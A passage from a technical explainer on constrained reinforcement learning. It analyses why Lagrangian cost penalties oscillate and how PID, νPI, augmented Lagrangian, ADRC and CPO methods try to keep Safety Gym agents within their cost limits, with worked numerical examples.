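The equation for x is the policy update, which moves towards higher return and, with strength λ, towards lower cost. The equation for λ is the multiplier update, and it holds as long as λ is above zero. Differentiating the policy equation with respect to time gives

$$\ddot x = -\big(\nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g\big)\dot x - \dot\lambda\, \nabla g.$$

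Substituting ηg for $\dot\lambda$ and moving everything to one side gives

$$\ddot x + A\dot x + \eta\, g\, \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

This is the equation of a damped oscillator. The term $\ddot x$ is inertia, which ordinary gradient descent lacks. It arises here because λ is still high when cost gets back to the limit, so λ keeps pushing cost down. The term $A\dot x$ is friction, which depends on how sharply return and cost curve as the policy changes. The term $\eta g \nabla g$ is the spring, which pulls the policy towards the limit more strongly the further away cost is.

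Platt and Barr also define an energy, $\tfrac12|\dot x|^2 + \tfrac12\eta g^2$, which falls at the rate $\dot x^\top A \dot x$. If A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction of movement, the energy falls to zero and the system settles at the limit. Nothing guarantees this for a neural network policy. In one of Platt and Barr's examples, a signal-decoding problem with a linear objective, the oscillation did not die down until they added a squared penalty on the constraint.

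The two-policy robot has no friction at all. Each extra unit of average cost is worth 0.2 in return, so both quantities are linear and A is zero. Suppose the robot changes its mixture of fast and cautious episodes gradually, and let x now be its average cost. In suitable units of time,

$$\dot x = 0.2 - \lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = \eta(x - 25).$$

The solution, for swings of height C that are small enough to keep the cost between 10 and 60 and λ above zero, is

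$$x = 25 + C\cos(\sqrt{\eta}\,t), \qquad \lambda = 0.2 + C\sqrt{\eta}\,\sin(\sqrt{\eta}\,t).$$

A sine wave trails a cosine wave by a quarter of a cycle, so λ peaks a quarter cycle after cost does.

| Point in the cycle | Average cost | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Start | At its highest | 0.2, rising fastest |
| One quarter | 25, falling fastest | At its highest |
| One half | At its lowest | 0.2, falling fastest |
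| Three quarters | 25, rising fastest | At its lowest |

The penalty lags the violation by a quarter cycle, so it is strongest just as one violation ends and weakest just as the next begins. Stooke and colleagues saw this delay on the level 1 Button task with the four-legged Doggo robot, where cost and λ oscillated throughout training. They saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. In Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods oscillated around the limit more than methods such as CPO, which restrict each policy update directly.

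In this model, a larger η shortens the cycle. It also reduces the swings in cost if the policy starts at the limit with the same push towards higher cost. Similarly, when Stooke and colleagues increased η on the level 2 Goal task with Doggo, the swings became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared, but return also fell. On the Button task, an η of 0.1 made λ jump between extremes, so reward had almost all the weight in some updates and almost none in others.

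*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. A higher learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller, probably because the algorithm uses one learning rate for both the policy and the multiplier λ. If both speed up in the same proportion, the system goes through the same oscillation in less time. Making the multiplier faster relative to the policy reduces the swings.

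### When the agent learns something new

The spring model treats return and cost as fixed functions, but what the agent can earn by taking risks changes as it learns. A robot that can barely walk gains little from entering a forbidden zone. Once it can run, it may earn a lot of reward by entering, and the λ needed to keep it out rises sharply.

This seems to be what happened to the primal-dual baseline of Achiam and colleagues in Ant-Circle, the task of running in a circle that is partly out of bounds. The ant stayed roughly within its cost limit of 10 until about iteration 350, or 35 million time steps, when it learned to run and its cost spiked. A designer who stopped the run at iteration 300 would have had little reason to expect the spike.

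With η = 0.01, an excess cost of 10 raises λ by only 0.1 per iteration, and each iteration contains 200 episodes of 500 steps. A fixed penalty coefficient of 1 was too weak to restrain the ant, so λ presumably had to rise above 1. If λ starts at 0, the excess costs must add up to at least 100 over the iterations, which is ten times the limit, before it gets there. With η = 0.001 they would have to add up to at least 1,000. Achiam and colleagues also tried that setting and found that it performed worse.

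They argue that starting λ at a high value doesn't solve this either, because λ may have fallen by the time the agent learns the new skill and then has to rise again. The baseline usually ended with a policy that satisfied the limit, but it didn't stay within the limit throughout training.

### An average that no policy achieves

Suppose the robot in the two-policy example adapts completely to each new λ instead of gradually. It drives fast whenever λ is below 0.2 and cautiously otherwise. With η = 0.001, each update raises λ by 0.035 if the robot drives fast and lowers it by 0.015 if it drives cautiously. If λ starts at 0, the robot drives fast for the first six updates, which raises λ to 0.21. λ then repeats a ten-update cycle between 0.185 and 0.23, and the robot drives fast in three of the ten updates.

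Over each cycle, the run therefore has the same average cost (25) and return (13) as the best feasible mixture. But every fast policy still exceeds the limit by 35. Reducing η keeps λ closer to 0.2, but the cost still jumps between 10 and 60. If "final cost" is an average over the last stretch of training, the run appears to meet the limit exactly, although none of its policies has a cost near 25. Someone who saves the policy from the last update has, in effect, a 30% chance of getting the fast one.

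Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can happen in general. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. The best policy is to flip a fair coin at every step to choose between the two available moves. Only equal weights on the regions make this policy optimal, but they make every other policy optimal too. So a method that can only choose weights cannot single out the best policy.

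They also prove that if λ keeps changing and the agent keeps following the best policy for the current λ, its behaviour satisfies the constraints in the long run and its return comes close to the optimum. This guarantee doesn't hold if the updates stop and the agent keeps the latest policy, so they train a policy that takes λ as an extra input and continue to update λ after training. For the two-policy robot, this would produce the right mixture of fast and cautious driving over time, though there would still be stretches of fast driving. The method also requires someone to keep measuring cost after deployment.

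### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Papers often justify Lagrangian methods by saying that they converge to the best feasible policy. One basis for this is a theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). For any λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the highest value of $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$ that a policy can reach. D(λ) is never less than the best feasible return, because the penalty $\lambda(J_C - d)$ is zero or negative for a feasible policy. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest value of D(λ) and the best feasible return.

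In the two-policy example, the fast policy scores 20 − 35λ and the cautious one scores 10 + 15λ. The higher of the two scores is minimized at λ = 0.2, where both equal 13. The best feasible return is also 13, so the duality gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero in every CMDP with bounded rewards and costs if some policy stays strictly within the limits. Their proof requires that the agent can mix policies, so it doesn't contradict the cosine example, where mixing was impossible. For neural network policies, they show that the gap is at most proportional to the network's error in approximating arbitrary policies. They acknowledge that this result doesn't cover most networks in use, which output only the mean and sometimes the variance of an action.

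If the duality gap is zero, we can compute the best achievable return from the right λ, but training with that λ may not produce the best policy. For example, at λ = 0.2, driving fast all the time also scores 13.

Other proofs show that the policy itself converges, but they usually require λ to change much more slowly than the policy, so that λ is effectively constant while the policy adapts. Changing λ slowly conflicts with safety during training, because halving η doubles the minimum summed excess. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that a guarantee of eventual convergence allows any amount of oscillation beforehand, and that methods with two very different speeds are hard to tune.

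Some guarantees hold after a finite number of updates, but most of them apply to an average over training or to a mixture policy. Using a mixture policy means saving every policy and picking one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the limit holds only on average over the random choice. The two-policy robot's mixture is what the designer wanted if the robot picks again before every episode, but if it picks once and keeps the result, there is a 30% chance that its cost will average 60 from then on.

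Müller and colleagues call this problem error cancellation. Theorists measure violations during learning as regret. Weak regret adds up $J_C - d$ over all episodes, including the negative values, so a very cautious episode can cancel a dangerous one. Strong regret adds up only the positive values, so it equals the summed excess cost when there is one policy per episode. In the ten-update cycle above, weak regret doesn't grow, while strong regret grows by 105 every cycle.

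### Guarantees for the last policy

To obtain a guarantee for the final policy, both Ding and colleagues and Müller and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness (entropy) to the agent's objective and a weak pull on λ towards zero. The entropy bonus provides the curvature, and so the friction, that the two-policy example lacked. If the bonus has weight τ, the robot's best response is no longer to switch abruptly at 0.2. Instead, it drives fast with probability

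$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(50\lambda - 10)/\tau}}.$$

With τ = 1, this is 30% when λ is 0.217. If η is 0.001 and λ starts at 0, λ rises to 0.217 and stays there, ignoring the weak pull towards zero. A single policy now has a cost of 25 and a return of 13. But the cost is above the limit while λ rises, and the summed excess is still 0.217/0.001 = 217. Friction stops the violations from recurring but doesn't remove the initial overshoot.

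Müller and colleagues tested their regularised method on small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They had to make the reward and the constraint conflict, because otherwise the limit is easy to satisfy and nothing oscillates. The ordinary primal-dual method kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran, while the regularised method's oscillations died down.

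Their theorem guarantees much less than these experiments suggest. It bounds strong regret after K episodes by roughly $K^{0.93}$, so running a million times as many episodes reduces the guaranteed average violation by a factor of only about 2.6. The theorem guarantees a final policy within ε of both the best return and the limit only after a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, so halving ε takes about a thousand times as many updates. Müller and colleagues say the theoretical settings are too pessimistic, and they chose the settings for their experiments by trial and error.

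Lu and colleagues reduce the exponent to 3.5, so halving ε takes about eleven times as many policy updates. Their method needs a good starting policy, which it gets by solving the problem accurately for the initial λ. Letting the policy catch up with λ lowers the exponent further, to 2.75 with two policy updates for each change in λ and towards 2 with many. Unlike many earlier results, theirs doesn't assume that training episodes can begin in any state, including, for a robot, inside a hazard. But it only applies to problems small enough to list every state, or to policies that combine a fixed set of features in a simple way. It doesn't cover Safety Gym agents, which face too many states to list and learn their own features with a neural network.

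## Does PID control stop the oscillation?

PID control is a standard engineering method for holding a quantity, such as an oven's temperature, at a target. It combines proportional, integral and derivative responses to the gap between the quantity and its target. Stooke and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the ordinary multiplier update is the integral part alone, because λ is a running sum of past violations. When they added the other two parts, the cost oscillations in their experiments mostly died away. Later tests by other researchers gave more mixed results.

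### The rule and what each term does

After each batch of episodes, the PID-Lagrangian method computes three quantities and combines them:

$$\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\ I_{k-1} + \Delta_k), \qquad \partial_k = \max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1})\big)$$

$$\lambda_k = \max(0,\ K_P\Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D\partial_k)$$

Δ is the current error, I is the accumulated error and ∂ is the latest rise in cost. The designer chooses the three gains, $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. If $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method, and $K_I$ is the step size η.

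Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the average cost is 20 at one update, then 20, 30, 40, 30 and 20 over the next five. All the gains in use are 0.01.

| Update | Cost | Error Δ | Accumulated error I | λ, integral only | λ, with proportional | λ, with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
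| 4 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 20 | −5 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With integral control alone, λ peaks at update 4, when cost is already falling. With the proportional term, it peaks at update 3, together with cost. It then starts to fall at update 4 even though cost is still above the limit. (The table keeps the costs fixed to show the timing. In real training, a higher λ would also lower the costs that follow.)

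The derivative term adds 0.10 while cost is rising and nothing afterwards. It can also raise λ before any violation. If cost rises from 10 to 20, it is still 5 below the limit (an error of −5), but the rise of 10 makes λ equal to 0.05.

The integral term is still necessary, because a proportional term alone can't hold cost at the limit. If the task requires a λ of 0.2 and $K_P$ is 0.01, cost has to stay 20 above the limit to keep λ at that value. A squared penalty has the same weakness.

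### Where the damping comes from

In the oscillator equation for the Lagrangian method, friction depended on how return and cost curve, and the two-policy robot had none. Adding a proportional term changes the multiplier's rate of change to $\dot\lambda = K_I(x - 25) + K_P\dot x$, where x is the robot's average cost. Its policy still follows $\dot x = 0.2 - \lambda$. Differentiating the policy equation and substituting gives

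$$\ddot x + K_P\,\dot x + K_I\,(x - 25) = 0.$$

The proportional gain now acts as friction. With $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_P = 0.02$, each swing is about 53% as high as the one a full cycle earlier. If $K_P$ is 0.2 or more, the oscillation disappears. But too high a gain makes the robot slow to respond. At $K_P = 2$, cost approaches the limit about twenty times more slowly than at $K_P = 0.2$.

Stooke and colleagues derive the general version, in which the friction matrix A becomes

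$$A + K_P\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^\top.$$

The added matrix is the outer product of a vector with itself, so it never reduces friction. It adds friction only to policy changes that alter cost. A squared penalty adds a similar term, plus a second term that depends on the cost function's curvature and can be negative.

In the two-policy example, the derivative term instead slows the cost while it is rising, dividing the speed of the rise by $1 + K_D$. With $K_I = 0.001$, no proportional term and λ starting at zero, the robot overshoots the limit by about 6.3. A $K_D$ of 3 halves this to about 3.2, but the swings then continue at that height because there is still no damping.

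PID control does not prevent all of the initial violations. Once cost settles at 25, the proportional and derivative terms are both zero, so the integral term must supply the whole λ of 0.2. With $K_I = 0.001$, the summed excess cost is still at least 200, as it was without PID. Damping prevents later swings from adding to that total.

### The 2020 experiments

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and tuned the gains by hand. Because cost estimates are noisy, they smoothed the signals for the proportional and derivative terms with running averages. Each new batch contributed 5% to the average for the proportional term and 10% to the one for the derivative term. The derivative term compared costs 15 updates apart.

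The first test used the level 1 Button task with the Doggo robot, at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. With $K_I = 0.01$ and no proportional term, both cost and return oscillated. Setting $K_P$ to 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits, and return stayed high.

Experiments on the level 2 Goal task with Doggo and a limit of 50 tested a wide range of integral gains $K_I$ with proportional gains $K_P$ of 0, 0.25 and 1. With either positive $K_P$, most of the oscillation fell to the level of the background noise once $K_I$ was above 0.0001. Returns stayed fairly high as long as $K_I$ was below 0.1, so the workable values of $K_I$ span roughly a factor of a thousand.

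They also plotted final return against summed excess cost, with each point averaging four runs at one value of $K_I$. Proportional control reached combinations of high return and low excess cost that integral control did not reach at any $K_I$ they tried. This is stronger evidence than smoother cost curves, because a method can also reduce oscillation by making the agent too cautious to earn a high return.

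The pattern held on three more level 1 tasks: Goal with Point at a limit of 25, Button with Car at 50 and Button with Doggo at 200. Proportional control reduced the summed excess whenever $K_I$ was below 0.1. Above that value, the integral term reacted so quickly that the proportional term made little difference.

The paper describes its results as a new state of the art compared with those of Ray and colleagues, but its plots compare only versions of its own PPO agent, on four of the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments.

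A larger integral gain, $K_I$, also removed the oscillation on the Doggo Goal task, but return fell. To find out why, Stooke and colleagues compared three agents on the Doggo Button task. Two had a moderate $K_I$ of 0.001, one with proportional control and one without, and the third had integral control alone with a $K_I$ of 0.1. The third agent kept cost under control but ended with a lower return than the agent with proportional control.

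Noise seems to be the reason. Suppose λ is 0.2 and one batch happens to average 10 above the limit. At $K_I = 0.001$, λ rises to 0.21 and the weight on reward hardly changes. At $K_I = 0.1$, λ jumps to 1.2 and the weight on reward, 1/(1 + λ), falls from 83% to 45%. The agent with proportional control had a steadier λ and could learn from reward at every update.

A proportional term would also pass noise into λ without smoothing it. But its effect disappears once the error does, while the integral term carries each error forward until later errors cancel it.

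Derivative control removed the overshoot on the Doggo Button task at a cost limit of 200, with or without a proportional term. It also slowed the rise in cost toward the limit. In two further tests, the limit increased after five million steps, from 10 to 35 for Point on the Goal task and from 50 to 100 for Car on the Button task. Cost rose more gradually with derivative control and overshot the new limit less. A gradual rise is useful if people are monitoring a robot and may need to intervene.

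However, the derivative term is positive when the estimated cost rises and zero when it falls, so noise alone gives it a positive average. If the estimates alternate between 20 and 30 while the true cost stays at 25, the unsmoothed term averages $5K_D$. This acts as a small permanent penalty, which may be part of why the cost stays below the limit.

### When the rewards change scale

Like η in the plain method, all three gains have to grow in proportion to the rewards. The balance between reward and cost can also shift within a single run as the agent improves.

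Stooke and colleagues propose rescaling the cost gradient to match the reward gradient. (A gradient here is the direction and strength with which a signal pulls on the policy's parameters.) With $u = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the policy update becomes

$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_R - u\,\beta\,\nabla J_C, \qquad \beta = \frac{\|\nabla J_R\|}{\|\nabla J_C\|}.$$

If the reward gradient has length 6 and the cost gradient has length 2, β is 3. If the rewards grow tenfold, the reward gradient grows to 60 and β to 30, so the relative strength of the reward and cost terms stays the same. The two terms are equally strong when λ is 1, whatever units the rewards and costs are in.

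The rescaling also gives λ a natural target. At the best policy that just meets the limit, no small change can raise return without raising cost, so the pulls from reward and cost must cancel, which happens at λ = 1 after rescaling. A designer could therefore start λ at 1 instead of guessing, although the experiments started it at 0.

The main test used the level 1 Goal task with Point, a cost limit of 25, $K_I = 0.001$ and $K_P = 0.1$, with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without rescaling, cost and return differed widely between the three runs during training, and λ settled at values roughly ten times apart or was still rising towards them. With rescaling, the runs were nearly identical. Tests with integral control, including some on the harder Doggo Goal task, gave similar results. An alternative version, which measured how far each signal would move the policy's behaviour instead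 of its parameters, also worked, but less uniformly.

The method still depends on the scale of cost. The controller multiplies its gains by an error in cost units, so a task with a limit of 200 and errors of 80 gets a much stronger response than one with a limit of 25 and errors of 10. The main PID experiments also didn't use the rescaling, so their gains still depended on each task's rewards.

### What other researchers found

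The *Case Study* in the documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, supports the original result. It compares PPO-Lagrangian with a PID version on four tasks, using five random seeds and ten million steps. PPO-Lagrangian often oscillated strongly, and the PID version markedly reduced the most extreme costs.

The evidence is weaker than it appears because the plots pool episodes from all of training, so a single early overshoot can produce the same distribution of costs as repeated swings. OmniSafe also dropped data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. This can remove the largest violations, even though the maximum violation is one of the things to measure.

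Other comparisons found less benefit. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian even after considerable tuning, and Spoor and colleagues found that PID agents often exceeded their limits. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, a PID version of soft actor-critic (SAC) oscillated less than the plain Lagrangian version, but its return was often lower. That paper doesn't report its PID gains, so the low return could come from poor tuning.

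Controlling several costs at once seems harder than controlling one. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control with several constraints, using gains similar to those in the 2020 paper. Only a narrow range of settings, such as $K_I = 0.001$, kept costs fairly steady near their limits. The policy update combines all the constraints, so a change in one multiplier can disturb the costs that the other multipliers control.

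PID did better than theory predicted in a test with changing conditions. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies environments that vary slowly and periodically. This variation can lock a plain Lagrangian agent into a lasting oscillation. At one strength of variation, PID agents locked into the oscillation in only 2 of 50 runs. At one frequency, the theory predicted that at least 6 of 10 runs would lock, but none did. The PID agents still moved with the variation, however, and recovered only a fifth to a quarter of the return that the plain agents lost.

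### νPI: why momentum makes things worse

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, drop the derivative term and smooth the error in the proportional term. Their method, νPI, sets

$$\xi_t = \nu\,\xi_{t-1} + (1-\nu)\,e_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_0 + K_P\,\xi_t + K_I\sum_{\tau \le t} e_\tau,$$

where e is the constraint error and ν sets the amount of smoothing. As before, λ can't go below zero. With ν = 0, this is ordinary PI control.

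Common momentum methods, which add part of the previous step to the next one, are provably special cases of νPI with a negative $K_P$. For example, the "heavy ball" method with a step size of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9 corresponds to $K_I = 0.1$ and $K_P = -0.9$. A negative proportional gain amplifies oscillation instead of damping it, because it makes λ rise more strongly while the violation is shrinking and less strongly while it is growing. This helps explain why methods that train neural networks well can be poor at updating multipliers.

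None of the experiments involves reinforcement learning. In the first, a simple classifier had to separate two kinds of iris flower with a margin. Sohrabi and colleagues tuned every method by grid search, and only νPI converged to the correct multipliers. Raising $K_P$ widened the range of $K_I$ values that worked.

In the second experiment, an image classifier was limited to 30% active connections in each layer. Plain gradient ascent on the multipliers left layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, which wasted capacity. With νPI, layers ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. Resetting each multiplier to zero once its constraint was satisfied also avoided the waste, but some layers exceeded the limit by as much as 1.2 points. All methods used the same step size, but νPI had an extra gain, set to 8 for every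 layer.

The third experiment required a classifier to give positive predictions at equal rates across ten demographic groups. Plain gradient ascent and νPI both ended with a maximum violation of about 1.7%, compared with 20% for an unconstrained classifier. Without smoothing, νPI's multipliers were unstable, even though the experiment measured the constraint exactly over the whole training set. In Safety Gym, a robot's cost estimate comes from a few dozen episodes, so smoothing probably matters at least as much there.

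### Augmented Lagrangian methods

An augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. For a constraint error g, multiplier λ and penalty factor ρ, the effective weight on an active constraint is λ + ρg. The ρg term changes immediately with the current error, like the proportional term in PID control.

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method are equivalent when training takes a single gradient step between multiplier updates. In that case, the augmented method's convergence guarantees also apply to PI control. But PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch, and Stooke and colleagues made eight passes over each one, so the result doesn't strictly cover their PID experiments.

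*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea in a method called ALaM, which uses a network to predict a multiplier λ for each state. Such a network can oscillate more than a single λ, because raising the penalty in one state also changes it in similar states. ALaM trains the network to predict the target max(0, λ + ρg), where g is the predicted future cost from that state minus a tolerance, usually 0.1. If λ is 0.2, ρ is 2 and g is 0.3, the target is 0.8. When violations are too large, ρ grows by 1% at a time, to a maximum of 5.

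The experiments cover eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and four million steps each. SAC combined with ALaM had the best overall balance of cost and return. The plain Lagrangian versions of SAC oscillated strongly, and the PID version was too cautious on the Button tasks. Oscillation increased when plain gradient ascent replaced the regression towards a target, so the squared penalty doesn't explain the whole improvement. The results are hard to compare with the others because the paper shows violations only as curves and its constraint is much stricter than an average cost of 25 per episode.

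### ADRC: a moving target and an estimate of disturbances

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another engineering technique. ADRC changes PID control in two ways.

The controller tracks a target cost that starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly to the limit, which avoids a sudden rise in λ at the start of training. If cost starts at a steady 65, the limit is 25 and the speed setting is 0.1, the target is about 54 after ten time units, 41 after twenty and 27 after fifty. An "observer" estimates how much factors other than λ are raising or lowering cost, such as the agent learning to move faster, and the controller adjusts λ to cancel their effect.

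Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of robot and task with four learning algorithms. The table gives PPO results for four of these combinations. Each entry is the share of training episodes with a cost above 25, followed by the average cost in brackets.

| Task and robot | Plain Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button, Car | 90% (84) | 85% (69) | 50% (34) |
| Circle, Car | 47% (34) | 53% (31) | 21% (19) |
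| Goal, racing car | 81% (54) | 72% (49) | 47% (30) |
| Push, racing car | 58% (36) | 71% (50) | 47% (29) |

PID had a higher violation rate than the plain method on two of the four tasks, although the results varied by around 20 percentage points between seeds. ADRC had the lowest rate on all four, but its average cost over training was above the limit on three. With other learning algorithms, ADRC was sometimes worse than the plain method. On the Button task with the racing car, ADRC agents exceeded the limit in 85% of episodes with DDPG and 84% with TD3, compared with 76% and 72% for the plain method.

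The violation rate also favours cautious agents. A policy with an average cost of exactly 25 is feasible, but it may exceed 25 in about half of its episodes. On the Hopper speed-limit task with TRPO, ADRC had a violation rate of 1%, compared with 39% for PID, but its average cost was only 12 and its average return in training was 1,081, compared with 1,448 for PID.

The PID baseline used OmniSafe's default gains for every task, 0.1 for $K_P$ and 0.01 for both $K_I$ and $K_D$. ADRC can be rewritten as PID control around the moving target, with gains that depend on the observer's speed ω. If ω is 1, the equivalent gains are 0.11, 0.1 and 1.01. ADRC may therefore have done better partly because it reacted faster.

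Two further tests suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. On the Goal task with the racing car, Zhang and colleagues removed either the moving target or the adaptive ω from ADRC. The violation rates were 54% and 65% (the paper's tables disagree about which is which), compared with 33% for full ADRC and 79% for PID. On the Push task with Car, raising the PID baseline's $K_D$ from 0.01 to 1 lowered its violation rate from 67% to 51%, still far above ADRC's 16% in the same set of runs. On the Button task, the same change raised PID's average cost from 90 to 114.

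### Has the tuning gone away?

Zhang and colleagues present ADRC as a way to avoid the trial and error of PID tuning, since it calculates ω from observed costs. But the designer still chooses the speed of the moving target and two other gains. On the Push task with Car, changing the speed from 0.15 to 0.2 reduced PPO's violation rate from 57% to 12%. Raising one of the gains from 0.1 to 1 increased the rate from 16% to 86%, which is worse than PID with default settings.

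The 2020 PID controller has three gains, two smoothing constants and a delay to set, whereas the fixed penalty it replaces has only one number, λ. Belouadah and colleagues list the extra settings as the trade-off for the controller's smoother behaviour. Ji and colleagues warn that too large a proportional gain makes λ oscillate and too small a gain makes it slow to respond. They add that a large derivative gain makes λ sensitive to noise.

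Some attempts to make the controller easier to tune have drawbacks. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the integral term grows very quickly if the limit is tight and the untrained agent is unsafe. With a limit of 5 and a cost of 60, it grows by 55 at every update. The paper replaces the sum with a running average, which can't exceed the largest recent error. But the average falls to zero if cost stays at the limit, so a task that needs a positive λ will settle above its limit, as it would with proportional control alone.

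Still, choosing gains is usually easier than choosing λ. An integral controller finds the right λ automatically, and in the 2020 experiments, adding a proportional term allowed this to work with a wide range of $K_I$ values. Sohrabi and colleagues also found that raising $K_P$ steadily increased damping, so a designer can find a good value by repeatedly halving the search range. Ramirez and colleagues searched for a fixed penalty coefficient in the same way, but they had to find a value that met the limit, whereas a controller's gains mainly affect how the controller reaches it.

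The wide range comes from one research group's experiments with a single constraint, and the later results give little reason to expect one set of gains to work across tasks. Tuning is also a safety problem if training takes place on a physical robot, because a designer who tries ten sets of gains to find the one with the fewest violations has to accept the violations from all ten runs.

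## Why did constrained policy optimization miss its limits?

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) should avoid the lag that causes overshoot, because it computes λ from scratch at every update. It stayed close to its limits in the 2017 experiments by Achiam and colleagues, but in 2019 it exceeded them on almost every Safety Gym task.

### One CPO update

CPO builds on TRPO, which keeps each new policy inside a "trust region" around the old one. The designer sets the region's size with δ, a cap on the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two policies choose actions. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01. For a robot with one control and a fixed amount of randomness, that lets the average command shift by about 14% of the command's standard deviation.

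Each update has up to five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes. Estimate its cost $J_C$ and two gradients, g for return and b for cost.
2. Use the gradients as linear predictions. A change x in the policy's parameters should raise return by $g^\top x$ and cost by $b^\top x$.
3. Find the x that raises predicted return most while staying in the trust region and keeping predicted cost within the limit.
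4. Check the proposed policy against less simplified estimates from the same batch, and shorten the step until it passes. This is the line search.
5. If no step inside the trust region can bring predicted cost down to the limit, ignore reward and take the step that lowers cost most. This is the recovery step.

With $c = J_C - d$ for the current excess and H for the matrix that approximates KL divergence, the problem in step 3 is

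$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

When the limit is within reach, the solution has the form

$$x = \frac{1}{\alpha}H^{-1}(g - \lambda b), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\alpha c + g^\top H^{-1} b}{b^\top H^{-1} b}\Big),$$

where α sets the length of the step and λ is again the weight on cost.

Suppose a policy has only two parameters, speed and steering. Raising speed by one unit adds 4 to return and 10 to cost, while improving steering by one unit adds 3 to return and nothing to cost. In these units, the trust region is a circle of radius 1, and the cost limit is 25.

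| Cost before | Change in speed | Change in steering | λ | Predicted cost | Predicted change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.80 | +0.60 | 0 | 18 | +5.0 |
| 20 | +0.50 | +0.87 | 0.23 | 25 | +4.6 |
| 25 | 0 | +1.00 | 0.40 | 25 | +3.0 |
| 30 | −0.50 | +0.87 | 0.57 | 25 | +0.6 |
| 40 | −1.00 | 0 | recovery | 30 | −4.0 |

When the current policy's cost is 10, the limit has no effect on the update. When it is 20, 25 or 30, the predicted cost after the update is exactly 25, which is the limit, so CPO leaves no margin for error. If the predictions are equally likely to be too high or too low, about half of the resulting policies will exceed the limit.

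### What the bound guarantees

The line search predicts the new policy's cost using a "surrogate". The surrogate estimates how much each changed action would add to future cost if the robot then went back to its old behaviour, averaged over the situations that the old policy visited. This is accurate for very small changes, but it misses the combined effect of changing many actions at once. Driving slightly faster for one step is harmless if the robot then brakes as usual, but driving faster at every step may leave it no room to brake.

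Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how much damage this can do. If an update solves the surrogate problem exactly, then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here γ is the discount factor, $J_C$ and d refer to discounted cost, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost in any state.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows an excess of about 1,400ε. But if cost is 0 or 1 per step, discounted cost can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Even with a limit of zero, the bound is tighter than this maximum only if ε is below about 0.07. ε can easily be larger when a robot is beside a hazard. If the new policy is ten percentage points more likely to drive into the hazard for one step, ε is at least 0.1, and the bound allows an excess of 140.

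The 2017 experiments used γ = 0.995, which makes the allowed excess about 5,600ε, when the most that discounted cost can reach is 200.

A smaller trust region would tighten the guarantee. Reducing the allowed excess from 1,400 to 5 would require steps 280 times shorter if ε stayed at 1, or about 17 times shorter if ε shrank in proportion to the step. Achiam and colleagues had also derived an update that replaces the trust region with steep penalties on policy change and is guaranteed to satisfy the limit. They chose the trust region because the guaranteed update would take steps too small to be practical.

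So the theorem doesn't guarantee a policy close to the limit at ordinary settings. It doesn't imply that the method will fail, either, since real errors can be far smaller than the worst case. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the algorithm used in practice, which relies on sampled estimates.

### The 2017 experiments

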